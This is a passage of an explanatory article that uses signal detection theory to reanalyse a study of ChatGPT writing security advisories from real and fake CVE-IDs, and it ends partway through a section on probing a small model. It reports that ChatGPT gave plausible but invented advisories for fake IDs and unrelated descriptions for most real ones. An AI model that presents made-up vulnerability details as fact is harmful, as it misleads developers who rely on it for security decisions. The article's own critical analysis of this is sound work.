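# Can a Language Model Tell Real CVE-IDs from Fake Ones? Separating Sensitivity from Response Bias

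## Signal detection theory and CVE-IDs: the background

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions that rest on uncertain evidence. A raw score mixes together how well someone can distinguish two kinds of item and how readily they answer "yes", and the theory separates the two. Psychologists use it for hearing tests and memory experiments, but the arithmetic fits any task with two kinds of item and two possible answers, including telling real CVE-IDs from invented ones. CVE-IDs are the public serial numbers of software vulnerabilities. In a study published in 2025, a human rater found ChatGPT's descriptions plausible for 96% of real CVE-IDs and 97% of made-up ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to work out what those two percentages measure.

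### CVE-IDs and security advisories

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue of publicly disclosed security flaws that began in 1999. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, defines a CVE-ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that a supplier and a customer know they mean the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the IDs and publish the matching records. Many are suppliers of the affected software, and others are open-source foundations, national response teams, researchers and bug-bounty firms. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, is the programme's secretariat. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to name at least one affected product and, if known, the type or cause of the flaw. A security advisory is a short notice based on such a record that lists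 the affected product and versions, gives the severity and describes the flaw. Suppliers publish their own advisories. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, adds severity scores and information about fixes to CVE records, and the code-hosting company GitHub keeps an Advisory Database for open-source packages.

A CVE-ID reveals almost nothing about the vulnerability it names. The CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change* gives the format as "CVE prefix + Year + Arbitrary Digits". The year is when somebody disclosed the flaw, published the record or reserved the number; according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does not depend on when the flaw entered the product. The digits, of which there can be more than four since a rule change in 2014, encode nothing about the product or the fault. Numbering authorities can request IDs in blocks,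 so neighbouring numbers may come from one supplier, and a number far above the highest of its year would be an obvious fake. Beyond these clues, a person or a model given only the ID can describe the vulnerability correctly only by having seen the record before or by looking it up. There are many such records. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that the year's disclosures had passed that figure. Some IDs are also neither clearly real nor clearly fake, because an authority may have reserved a number and published nothing under it, or may have rejected a record later, for instance as a duplicate. Anyone who builds a test has to decide how to classify those IDs.

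### Two overlapping distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of work in the early 1950s on noisy communication channels, where engineers had to decide whether a line carried a signal. David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which applied statistical decision theory to the human senses. The terms "signal" and "noise" are still used when the theory is applied to fields far from hearing and vision. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts and factory inspection among the theory's uses.

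Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a modern handbook chapter, starts with someone standing on a foggy street at night who hears what might be footsteps and sees what might be an outline. These impressions combine into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is coming. The number varies from night to night, even among nights when a person is coming or among nights when nobody is. It is higher on average when a person is coming, but the ranges for the two cases overlap, so a middling value could come from either.

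For CVE-IDs, the evidence might be a feeling of familiarity, the probability that a model assigns to a text, or how well the details of an advisory fit together. Real and fake IDs each produce a distribution of evidence, and the one for fakes is lower if the observer (the model, human rater or institution giving the verdict) can tell them apart at all. The observer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and answers yes to everything above it. On this view, a mistake need not be a guess, because some fakes look familiar and some real IDs don't.

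From here on, real CVE-IDs are the signal, fake ones are the noise, and a verdict of "real" or "plausible" counts as a yes. This gives four outcomes.

| | Answer: "real" or "plausible" | Answer: "fake" or "implausible" |
|---|---|---|
| Real CVE-ID | Hit | Miss |
| Fake CVE-ID | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that get a yes. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of fake items that get a yes. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so H and FA contain all the information in the table.

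### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose that both spreads of evidence are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so we can choose them to give the noise curve a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the signal curve is then the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. This distance is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"). Put the criterion at some point k on the same axis, and write Φ(x) for the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The two rates are the parts of each curve that lie above k:

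FA = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z undoes Φ. It turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(97.7%) is about 2, and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to both lines gives z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtract the first from the second and k disappears:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

This cancellation is the reason for using z, because it makes d′ the same wherever the observer puts the criterion. A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the observer cannot tell real from fake.

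Response bias, the tendency towards one answer whatever the item, needs a number of its own. The usual one is c, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, where the evidence favours neither answer. The midpoint lies at d′/2, so c = k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A negative c means the criterion lies to the left of the midpoint, so the observer is ready to say yes on weak evidence, while a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes. Readers should check which convention a paper uses, because Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, and Landy measures c from the middle of the noise curve, so his c is the k above.

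Now take two observers, each of whom judges equal numbers of real and fake CVE-IDs.

| | H | FA | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 | 0 |
| Second observer | 97.7% | 50% | 74% | about 2 | about −1 |

The first observer is clearly more accurate, but both have a d′ of 2, since z(84%) − z(16%) is 1 − (−1) and z(97.7%) − z(50%) is 2 − 0. The second observer has equally good evidence but sets the criterion one standard deviation lower, and so accepts nearly every real ID and half the fakes. To improve, the second observer needs to be stricter, and learning more about software vulnerabilities would not address the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from industry, where quality inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a drift in the criterion, and the remedies that work against drift would fail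 if the inspectors had instead become less able to see faults.

Not everyone accepts the bell curves. In the threshold models that Landy describes, the observer has no graded evidence, is either in a "detect" state or not, and may guess from there. This is plausible for CVE-IDs, since one may simply remember a record or not. In the simplest version, the observer recognises a share r of the real IDs, never wrongly recognises a fake, and says yes to a share g of everything else. Then FA = g and H = r + (1 − r)g, so r = (H − FA)/(1 − FA). The first observer's r is 81% and the second's is 95%. The first observer therefore scores higher on accuracy, the second scores higher on r, and the two have equal d′, although all three measures use the same four percentages. Each measure, even plain accuracy, assumes its own theory of the evidence. All three agree when H equals FA, where d′ and r are zero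 and accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake items is 50%.

### Where a sensible observer puts the criterion

A bias towards yes is not necessarily a fault. Two things ought to move the criterion: how common real items are, and what each kind of mistake costs. Landy derives the best setting for an observer who wants the highest average payoff. Measured from the midpoint, it is:

best c = (1/d′) × [ln(P(fake)/P(real)) + ln(V(fake)/V(real))]

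Here P is the share of items of each kind, V is how much better it is to be right than wrong about an item of that kind, and ln is the natural logarithm. With equal shares and equal stakes, both logarithms are zero, and so is the best c. If nine in ten IDs are real and the stakes are equal, the best c for an observer with a d′ of 2 is about −1.1, which is slightly more lenient than the second observer's criterion in the table. People who see CVE-IDs in suppliers' bulletins encounter hardly any fakes, so a lenient criterion is a good choice for them.

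Because the formula divides by d′, the best criterion becomes extreme when d′ is small. If the same observer had a d′ of only 0.1, the best c would be about −22, which in practice means always saying yes. When the evidence is nearly worthless, the best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. A long run of yeses can therefore come from a careful observer with very little evidence, and we can't tell from the yeses alone that the observer has any. In experiments, human observers tend to move the criterion in the right direction but not as far as the formula prescribes.

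### The ROC curve and the area under it

When d′ is fixed and the criterion varies, the pair (FA, H) traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a d′ of 2, the curve passes through both observers in the table, at (16%, 84%) and (50%, 97.7%), and through (2.3%, 50%), where a strict observer with a c of +1 would be. Sensitivity determines which curve an observer is on, and the criterion determines where on that curve. When d′ is 0, the curve is the diagonal H = FA. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the observer says yes to every real item and to no fake ones.

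The area under the curve, AUC, sums up sensitivity without reference to any one criterion. It also has a concrete meaning: draw one real and one fake item at random, and AUC is the chance that the real one has the stronger evidence. Under the two bell curves the difference between the two draws is itself normal, with mean d′ and variance 2 (one from each draw). The chance that the difference is positive is therefore:

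AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

That gives 0.5 for a d′ of 0, 0.76 for a d′ of 1 and 0.92 for a d′ of 2. The same number should be the observer's score in a forced-choice test, where the observer sees a real and a fake item side by side and picks the real one. A general readiness to say yes can't affect this score, because the observer must always choose one of the two items. Some bias can remain, because people often favour one position, such as the second.

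The formulas for d′ and for this AUC assume that both curves are normal and have equal standard deviations. If either assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion even when the overlap of the curves does not. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot reveal the problem, because a curve that meets both assumptions can be drawn through any single point. Testing the assumptions takes several points, which confidence ratings can provide from one experiment. If observers rate each item from 1 ("certainly fake") to 6 ("certainly real"), for example, the analyst can draw the line between yes and no at any of five places, and each gives a point on the ROC curve. If the assumptions hold, these points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 when plotted as z(H) against z(FA). The check is worth making for language models, since Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes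 below 1 in all three models he tested. When the slope is not 1, an AUC computed directly from the ratings is a safer measure than d′.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

An observer who says yes to all 100 real items has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. No one believes that the sensitivity is infinite too; with more items a miss would probably turn up. The common repair, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to every cell of the table of outcomes, which turns each rate into:

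(count + 0.5)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of real items when calculating H and the number of fake items when calculating FA. With the correction, 100 hits out of 100 become 100.5/101, or 99.5%, which has a z of about 2.58. A perfect score on 100 real and 100 fake items therefore gives a d′ of about 5.2, the highest possible for a test of that size. The correction hardly matters on ordinary data. For 47 hits and 21 false alarms, each out of 60, Landy gets a d′ of 1.17 without it and 1.15 with it.

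The choice of correction matters more when rates are near 0 or 1. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with an older rule that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, by half a case. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the truth, and when it erred it made d′ too small. The older rule could err in either direction. Both did worse as the observer became more lenient. With a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the older rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. Sensitivity is therefore hard to measure in an observer who says yes to nearly everything, because the estimate depends on only a few noes.

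### Why one yes-rate is never enough

Suppose someone tests only real CVE-IDs, and the observer accepts 97.7% of them. The hit rate H satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, so this result shows only that d′/2 − c is about 2. Because this is one equation with two unknowns, observers with very different sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) can have the same hit rate.

| d′ | c | H on real IDs | FA on fake IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
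| 4 | 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | −1 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The observer in the top row is close to perfect and the one in the bottom row cannot tell real from fake at all, yet their results on real IDs are identical. Testing only fakes has the same problem, since z(FA) = −d′/2 − c is also one equation with two unknowns. A high false-alarm rate could come from poor sensitivity, or from decent sensitivity with a very lenient criterion. A larger sample does not help, because another ten thousand real IDs would only estimate the 97.7% more precisely, and every row of the table would still fit.

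## The study of 100 real and 100 fake CVE-IDs

The figures of 96% and 97% come from *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho et al., 2025), a paper by six researchers in Indonesia and Japan. They studied how far developers can trust ChatGPT as a source on vulnerabilities, running their queries between April and June 2024 and publishing the results in June 2025. They asked whether ChatGPT (1) writes trustworthy advisories when given only a CVE-ID, (2) can detect fake IDs, and (3) can name the ID that belongs to a given advisory. Both figures are results for the first question, although the abstract presents them as evidence on the second.

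### The two sets of IDs

For the real set, the team downloaded all of GitHub's advisory data and drew 100 CVE-IDs at random. For each ID, they kept the title, affected product, severity, publication date, description and CWE-ID (a code for the type of weakness).

The difficulty of these IDs for a language model depends on which part of the database they came from. GitHub's staff review only some advisories, checking them and matching them to software packages. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of its 288,604 advisories, or 8.2%, as of August 2025. Many of the others concern products outside the package systems that GitHub supports. The one real advisory that Abdullah and colleagues print, for a flaw in the build server Jenkins, was reviewed. But if they sampled from the whole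 database, roughly nine in ten of their real IDs would be unreviewed, and many would belong to products that few people write about. A model could then know the famous vulnerabilities well and still do badly on this sample.

A Python script generated the fake set as random IDs with four or five digits after the year. The team looked up each ID in the NVD and discarded any they found. The remaining IDs included CVE-2021-6365 and CVE-2016-13580. Absence from the NVD is good evidence that an ID is fake, although the set could include a reserved ID with no published record. This probably matters little, because a model can't have learned much about a vulnerability that nobody has described in public.

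### A prompt with no room for "unknown"

The researchers typed their prompts into ChatGPT by hand, with no uploaded files and no fine-tuning. They began the prompt for the first question by telling ChatGPT that it would provide information about the given ID. They then required a title, the explicit name and version of the affected product, the severity, the CWE-ID, the publication date in the form YYYY-MM-DD, and a description, each after its own label. The last rule was "Return label only without other text."

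If the model had no information about an ID, or even had strong internal evidence that the ID was fake, adding a sentence to say so would break the last rule. Writing "unknown" after every label would break the rules about the product and the date. Only a complete advisory obeys all the instructions, and for a fake ID the model has to invent one. A model that recognised every fake would therefore produce the same kind of text as one that recognised none, as long as both followed the prompt. Chatbots do sometimes depart from a requested format to warn the user, but the ratings suggest that ChatGPT rarely or never did so here. This is some evidence of how ChatGPT weighs instructions against warnings, but very little evidence of whether it could tell the IDs apart.

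The researchers noticed that the prompt's wording greatly affected the answers. ChatGPT gave detailed answers when they told it to mention the affected product explicitly, and often gave vague or generic ones when they left such cues out. Some of the credibility they later measured therefore came from the prompt. They defend the use of bare IDs as realistic, since developers on Stack Overflow and Reddit do ask ChatGPT about CVE-IDs, including reserved ones. This is a fair defense of the bare IDs, but the strict format is less realistic, because a developer who simply asks what CVE-2021-6365 is leaves ChatGPT free to reply that it doesn't know.

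The paper doesn't name a model version, so its percentages describe ChatGPT as it was in spring 2024 and can't be attributed to a particular model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the release of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, about halfway through the study. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, people without a subscription could send GPT-4o a limited number of messages before ChatGPT automatically switched them to the older GPT-3.5. The study needed about 600 prompts if each item had its own, so on a free account the results could easily have included answers from both models.

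### Who judged the advisories

One human evaluator read the 200 texts and labelled each "reliable" or "unreliable". A text was reliable if there was "a possibility for someone to believe" that the advisory was real, even if it was incorrect. Texts with inconsistencies or implausible information were unreliable.

| ChatGPT's text written from | "Reliable" | "Unreliable" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real CVE-IDs | 96 | 4 |
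| 100 fake CVE-IDs | 97 | 3 |

In signal detection terms, the observer in this test is the evaluator and the items are ChatGPT's texts. ChatGPT itself gave no verdict on any ID. If texts from real IDs count as signal, the hit rate is 96% and the false-alarm rate is 97%, so d′ is about −0.1 and c is about −1.8. The evaluator said yes to nearly every text and was no more likely to do so when the ID was real. The d′ and c values apply only to one person judging these texts under this rule.

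Abdullah and colleagues read more into the ratings, explaining that developers may fail to notice a misleading answer because ChatGPT "does not detect whether the CVE-IDs are fake". The ratings can't support this, because a model that detected the fakes but followed the prompt anyway would have produced much the same texts for the evaluator. (They also asked ChatGPT directly about the fake IDs, and it flagged none of them, but that was a separate test with its own problems.) The ratings do support the more practical conclusion that someone who has only the text of such an advisory can't use its plausibility to work out whether the vulnerability exists.

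### The rule about years

The paper's one concrete example of an inconsistency that made an advisory unreliable is a publication year that differs from the year in the CVE-ID. But its own example of a genuine advisory has this inconsistency. That advisory is for CVE-2016-3722, the Jenkins flaw mentioned above, and the publication date in the paper's copy is 14 May 2022, six years after the year in the ID.

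The date is correct. GitHub's date marks the day an advisory first appeared in GitHub's own database, as Segal and colleagues explain. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, keeps a copy of GitHub's record, *GHSA-3857-xm38-jmq2* (2022). It shows that the NVD published the flaw on 17 May 2016 and GitHub published it on 14 May 2022. NVD's *CVE-2016-3722* includes a NIST analysis dated 18 May 2016, so the flaw was public that spring.

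A bulk import probably explains the six-year gap. GitHub (2022) announced on 8 June of that year that it had added all the older NVD records it was missing, which brought its database to more than 160,000 advisories. The Jenkins record, dated a few weeks earlier, probably came in with that import. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) attributes an isolated spike in reviewed advisories published in 2022 to the same import. A random draw from GitHub's database should therefore contain many genuine advisories with an old ID and a 2022 date. The years can also differ for reasons unrelated to GitHub. *The Rundown* (Jericho, 2021) describes how a flaw can receive a 2020 ID and become public only in 2021, when the supplier has a fix ready.

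So the rule counts a common feature of real records as a defect. If ChatGPT had reproduced GitHub's record of the Jenkins flaw word for word, including the date, the evaluator would have had to reject it. An invented advisory can also pass very easily, since the model only has to copy the year from the ID into the date field.

A control group would have exposed this. The researchers already had 100 genuine advisories, with nearly the same fields that they asked ChatGPT to fill in. They could have mixed these with ChatGPT's texts and had the same evaluator rate all 300, but the genuine ones were never rated. If the evaluator had also rated 97% of them "Reliable", we would know that the evaluator could not tell genuine advisories from ChatGPT's. If the figure had been only 60%, we would know that the rule favoured invented advisories over genuine ones. Without those ratings, we can compare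 the 96% only with the 97%, and both figures come from texts that ChatGPT wrote.

### Comparing the advisories with the true records

A credible advisory may still be wrong, so the authors ran a second comparison. For the 100 real IDs, the evaluator compared the wording and meaning of ChatGPT's description with the original and rated the pair on a five-step scale.

| Similarity to the true description | Meaning | Advisories |
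|---|---|---|
| Totally different | Unrelated | 95 |
| Quite different | Some connection, but mostly different | 3 |
| Somewhat different | Significant connections, with differences in detail or structure | 2 |
| Quite similar | Mostly the same | 0 |
| Similar | The same, or no noticeable difference | 0 |

Unlike the plausibility ratings, this result is evidence about what the model knew. A model that had memorized a record would tend to produce a matching description, and otherwise could match it only by luck. None of the 100 descriptions was mostly correct, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate of mostly correct descriptions for IDs drawn in this way was below about 3%.

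Even the five partial matches may overstate what ChatGPT remembered. Advisories are formulaic and often describe the same few kinds of flaw, so an invented one will sometimes resemble the real record by chance. Scoring each of ChatGPT's texts against the record of a different, randomly chosen ID would show how often that happens.

The two sets of ratings together show that plausibility is a weak measure. Of the 100 advisories for real IDs, 96 were rated "Reliable" and 95 were totally different from the truth, so at least 91 were both. A developer who looked up these vulnerabilities would nearly always have received a believable description of something else. Because the texts for real IDs were nearly all invented, just like the texts for fake ones, we would expect the two groups to get similar ratings, as they did at 96% and 97%.

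The 95% does not show that ChatGPT had no way of telling real IDs from fake ones. Recognising an ID as familiar takes much less memory than reciting its record, just as people often recognise a name but can't say anything about its owner. A model that met "CVE-2016-3722" in its training text might find it slightly more familiar than a random ID, yet be unable to produce the word "Jenkins". The similarity scores show that recall failed under this prompt, but not whether the model had weaker evidence that could have given it a d′ above zero.

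### From the advisory back to the ID

For the third question, the researchers reversed the task. They gave ChatGPT the text of an advisory and told it to return the CVE-ID, again with no other text. An answer counted as true only if the whole ID was right, so an ID with the correct year but the wrong number counted as false.

ChatGPT named the right ID for 94% of the 100 genuine advisories. When given the advisories it had written itself for real IDs, it recovered the original ID in 1% of cases. The results table shows that the remaining 6% are wrong answers to genuine advisories, although the abstract confusingly mentions them in a sentence about feeding generated advisories back to ChatGPT. "Fake" here means that the answer was wrong, and a wrong answer could still be the real ID of another vulnerability.

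The 1% is unsurprising. Almost none of those texts described anything that matched the record of the ID they came from, so the ID could not be recovered from them. The paper presents the low figure as a failure of consistency, but it mostly repeats the earlier finding that the texts were invented.

The 94% is much more interesting, because nobody could get 94 out of 100 right by guessing from well over 100,000 IDs. If ChatGPT did it from memory, then it had memorized a great deal of information linking IDs to vulnerabilities, and we would have to reconsider whether it could tell real IDs from fake ones. But memory is only one of at least three possible explanations.

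The simplest explanation is that the question contained the answer. The genuine advisory that the paper prints as an example begins with a line giving the CVE-ID, and the paper never mentions removing this line before the test. ChatGPT's own advisories would normally have lacked this line, because the first prompt did not ask for one. Copying would therefore account for both the 94% and the 1%. The 6% of errors fits less well, since copying an ID from the top of a short text is very easy for a language model.

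ChatGPT may also have searched the web. Subscribers had been able to use browsing since 2023, and BGR's *ChatGPT brings browse, vision, and more to free users* (2024) reported on 29 May that free users were getting it too. A web search is a good way to find a vulnerability's ID from its description, or its description from its ID. If ChatGPT had searched for the IDs in the first test, it is very unlikely that 95 of its 100 descriptions would have been unrelated to the actual vulnerabilities. Browsing could therefore explain the results only if ChatGPT used it for the third question and not for the first.

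The remaining possibility is that the model did remember the CVEs but could recall them only from the description. Recall could well be easier from the description than from the ID. A description contains a product name, version numbers and odd details, which web pages about the flaw repeat next to the ID, while a bare ID is a string of digits that looks like many others. Still, the gap would have to be enormous, since the model produced 94 exact IDs from descriptions but no mostly correct descriptions from IDs.

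Copying seems the most likely of the three explanations, but the published evidence isn't enough to be sure. Repeating the test with the ID deleted from each advisory and browsing turned off would settle the question and be easy to do. Until someone does this, the 94% can't be treated as evidence of what the model remembered.

### The authors' own caveats

Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not designed to be databases, and they present the study as a test of how people misuse them. They also acknowledge that one person did all the rating. They plan to study the effect of the prompt's wording further, and they suggest that later work could give partial credit for an ID that is nearly right. They are more careful about the direct question on fake IDs than in their abstract, writing that the result "does not imply complete model failure" and reflects the absence of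 any sign of uncertainty in ChatGPT's answers.

That last caveat applies even more strongly to the 96% and 97%, because the prompt there ruled out any sign of uncertainty. The study's practical advice is to check anything ChatGPT says about a vulnerability against a trusted database. The 95 unrelated descriptions are reason enough to do so, however one interprets those two figures.

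## What 96% and 97% say about sensitivity and bias

The rater accepted 96 of the 100 texts that ChatGPT wrote from real CVE-IDs and 97 of the 100 that it wrote from fake ones. We can use these rates to estimate the rater's criterion fairly precisely and the rater's sensitivity only roughly, but neither estimate measures what ChatGPT knew.

### Calculating d′ and c

On the standard bell curve, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.97) is 1.88, so:

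d′ = 1.75 − 1.88 = −0.13

c = −½(1.75 + 1.88) = −1.82

With the log-linear correction, the rates become 96.5/101 and 97.5/101, which give a d′ of −0.12 and a c of −1.76. Neither uncorrected rate is 0% or 100%, so the correction isn't essential here. The same two formulas appear in current work on language models, such as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), where a "yes" is a model's decision to act.

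A c of −1.82 is very lenient, since the rater rejected only the least convincing 3% or 4% of the texts. Taken literally, the negative d′ means the texts from fake IDs were slightly more plausible than those from real ones. But it comes from a difference of one text in a hundred, so we need a standard error to know how seriously to take it.

### How precise the estimates are

Another random draw of 200 IDs would have produced slightly different rates, and the z function magnifies small differences when a rate is close to 100%. The usual standard error allows for both effects. A share p based on n independent items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The slope of z at p is 1/φ(z(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, so a small error in p becomes an error 1/φ(z(p)) times as large in z(p). The two groups of texts are separate, so their variances add up:

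Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/(n φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA)/(n φ(z(FA))²)

| | Texts from real IDs | Texts from fake IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Standard error of the share | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Height of the bell curve at z | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| Magnification (1/height) | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| Standard error of z | 0.227 | 0.251 |

The standard error of d′ is the square root of 0.227² + 0.251², or 0.34, so its 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −0.8 to +0.5. Because c is minus half the sum of the same two z values, its standard error is half as large, 0.17, and its interval runs from about −2.1 to −1.5. The rater was clearly lenient towards these texts, but may have had little or no sensitivity.

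Suppose the rater took a forced-choice test, seeing one text from a real ID and one from a fake ID and having to pick the one from the real ID. Using AUC = Φ(d′/√2), the d′ estimate of −0.13 corresponds to 46% correct, and the ends of its interval correspond to 29% and 65%, where 50% is chance. The data are therefore consistent with a rater who does modestly better than chance. They are hard to reconcile with a d′ of 1 (76% correct), which is more than three standard errors from the estimate.

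The variance formula is an approximation published by Gourevitch and Galanter in 1967. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, compared it with exact calculations and found the resulting intervals quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, as long as d′ was no more than about 2.5. But he considered only observers with a c of 0. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, found that the approximation sometimes greatly overestimates the variance, and they tried no criterion more extreme than 0.5 in either direction. The CVE rater's criterion is far outside both ranges. However, applying Miller's exact method to rates of 96% and 97%, with the log-linear correction, gives a standard error of about 0.35, so the approximation is good enough here. The interval accounts only for chance in which items were chosen. A second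 rater might have differed from the first by much more, and we can't estimate that difference from one rater.

The estimate of d′ is rough because the rater rejected only seven texts, four from real IDs and three from fake ones. If the rater had instead rejected two from real IDs and five from fake ones, d′ would have been +0.41. With seven rejections, the result would have been statistically significant evidence of sensitivity at the usual 5% level only if all seven texts had come from fake IDs (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables).

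### How a lenient criterion squeezes percentages together

At a criterion lenient enough to give rates of 96% and 97%, the two rates would be close together even if the rater had some sensitivity, so their closeness doesn't show that sensitivity is nearly zero. The table gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that a rater would have at two criteria.

| d′ | At c = −1.82 | At c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
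| 0 | 97% and 97% | 50% and 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% and 94% | 60% and 40% |
| 1 | 99% and 91% | 69% and 31% |
| 2 | 99.8% and 79% | 84% and 16% |

A d′ of 0.5 separates the hit and false-alarm rates by 20 percentage points when the rater is unbiased, but by only 4 points at the criterion in the CVE study. For a d′ of 1, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 8. H − FA equals the area under the standard bell curve over an interval of width d′ centred |c| from the mean. The curve's height is 0.40 at the mean but only 0.076 at a distance of 1.82, so an interval of the same width covers about a fifth as much area there.

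The sampling error of a rate also shrinks near 100%, but not enough to make up for this. An unbiased rater with no sensitivity, judging the same 200 texts, would have given a standard error for d′ of 0.18 instead of 0.34. That rater would have needed only about 27 texts of each kind to match the study's precision. The lenient criterion therefore increased the error in d′ as much as discarding nearly three quarters of the texts would have.

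### What the estimate takes for granted

All these figures assume that plausibility follows a normal distribution in each group of texts and that the two distributions have the same standard deviation. One pair of rates can't test either assumption, because some d′ and c will always fit it perfectly. A different model with two free parameters would fit equally well and might give a different answer.

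The curves' widths would matter less in the middle of the scale. If a rater accepts exactly half of each group, both curves are centered at the criterion, and AUC is 50% whatever their widths. Near the ceiling, the rates describe only the lower tails of the curves, so the middle has to be extrapolated. The next table keeps the rates at 96% and 97% and changes only the assumed width of the curve for real IDs. The slope is that of z(H) plotted against z(FA), and equals the standard deviation for fake IDs divided by the one for real IDs.

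| Assumed slope | Curve for real IDs | AUC from 96% and 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Narrower | 0.37 |
| 1 | Equally wide | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | Wider | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | Much wider | 0.70 |

Even without sampling error, then, the same two rates could come from a rater who did worse than chance or from one who did clearly better. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.8 do occur. Cacioli found slopes between 0.54 and 0.84 in small language models at a standard setting, and notes that about 0.8 is typical of human recognition memory. Those slopes describe other tasks, though. The slope here should be closer to 1, because ChatGPT invented nearly all the advisories in both groups, so plausibility probably varies about as much in one group as in the other. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore still the best guess, but the support for it comes from the comparison with the true records, since the two rates alone are compatible with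 quite different values.

The threshold model assumes that the rater either recognises a text from a real ID or guesses. Its measure of sensitivity, (H − FA)/(1 − FA), is even more fragile when both rates are near 100%. Here it is −33%, which has to count as zero because a share of recognised texts can't be negative. If the rater had accepted two more texts from real IDs, it would have been +33%.

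### Do the rates measure more than willingness to say "plausible"?

The two rates establish little more than that the rater readily accepted ChatGPT's texts, and they set a loose upper limit on how well the rater's verdicts separated the two groups. Because c describes the rater's criterion relative to these texts, a lenient rater reading mediocre advisories and a strict rater reading excellent ones could both have a c of −1.82. We therefore can't tell how much of the 96% reflects the rater's leniency and how much reflects ChatGPT's skill at imitating advisories.

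People could draw three conclusions about failure from the near-equal rates, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The most modest conclusion is that the rater could not tell the texts apart. The data support this moderately well. The best estimate of sensitivity is about zero, and under the equal-variance model a d′ above about 0.5 is unlikely. However, Abdullah and colleagues asked the rater only whether someone might believe each text. A rater who suspected that an advisory came from a fake ID, but thought others would believe it, had to label it "Reliable". It is safer to conclude that the rater's verdicts did little, if anything, to distinguish the texts.

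The results only weakly support the stronger conclusion that the texts carried no trace of whether the ID was real, because one reader's yes-or-no verdict discards almost everything in a text. The five descriptions with some connection to the true record might be a trace, if chance would produce fewer. The dates might be another. If the rater applied the rule about matching years consistently, at least 193 of the 200 texts repeated the ID's year. Real IDs are more numerous in recent years, so if the researchers' script spread its fake IDs evenly over the years, a program could have separated the two groups better than chance by date alone. But that would reflect how the researchers made the fake IDs, and would not be evidence that ChatGPT recognised the real ones.

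The rates don't support the strongest conclusion, that ChatGPT had no information about whether an ID was real. Any such information had to pass from the model's internal state into the text, and from the text into the rater's verdict. Each step can lose information but can't create it. Verdicts that separated real IDs from fake ones would have shown that the texts contained some information about which were real. Since the verdicts didn't separate them, either the model lacked the information or it was lost on the way. The prompt could easily have caused such a loss, because it required a complete advisory for every ID.

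### The same answers with and without the information

An experiment on a small language model shows that a model's answers can completely hide information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed some premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half were invalid because of a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. This gives a d′ of 0 and, with the log-linear correction, a c of about −3.1.

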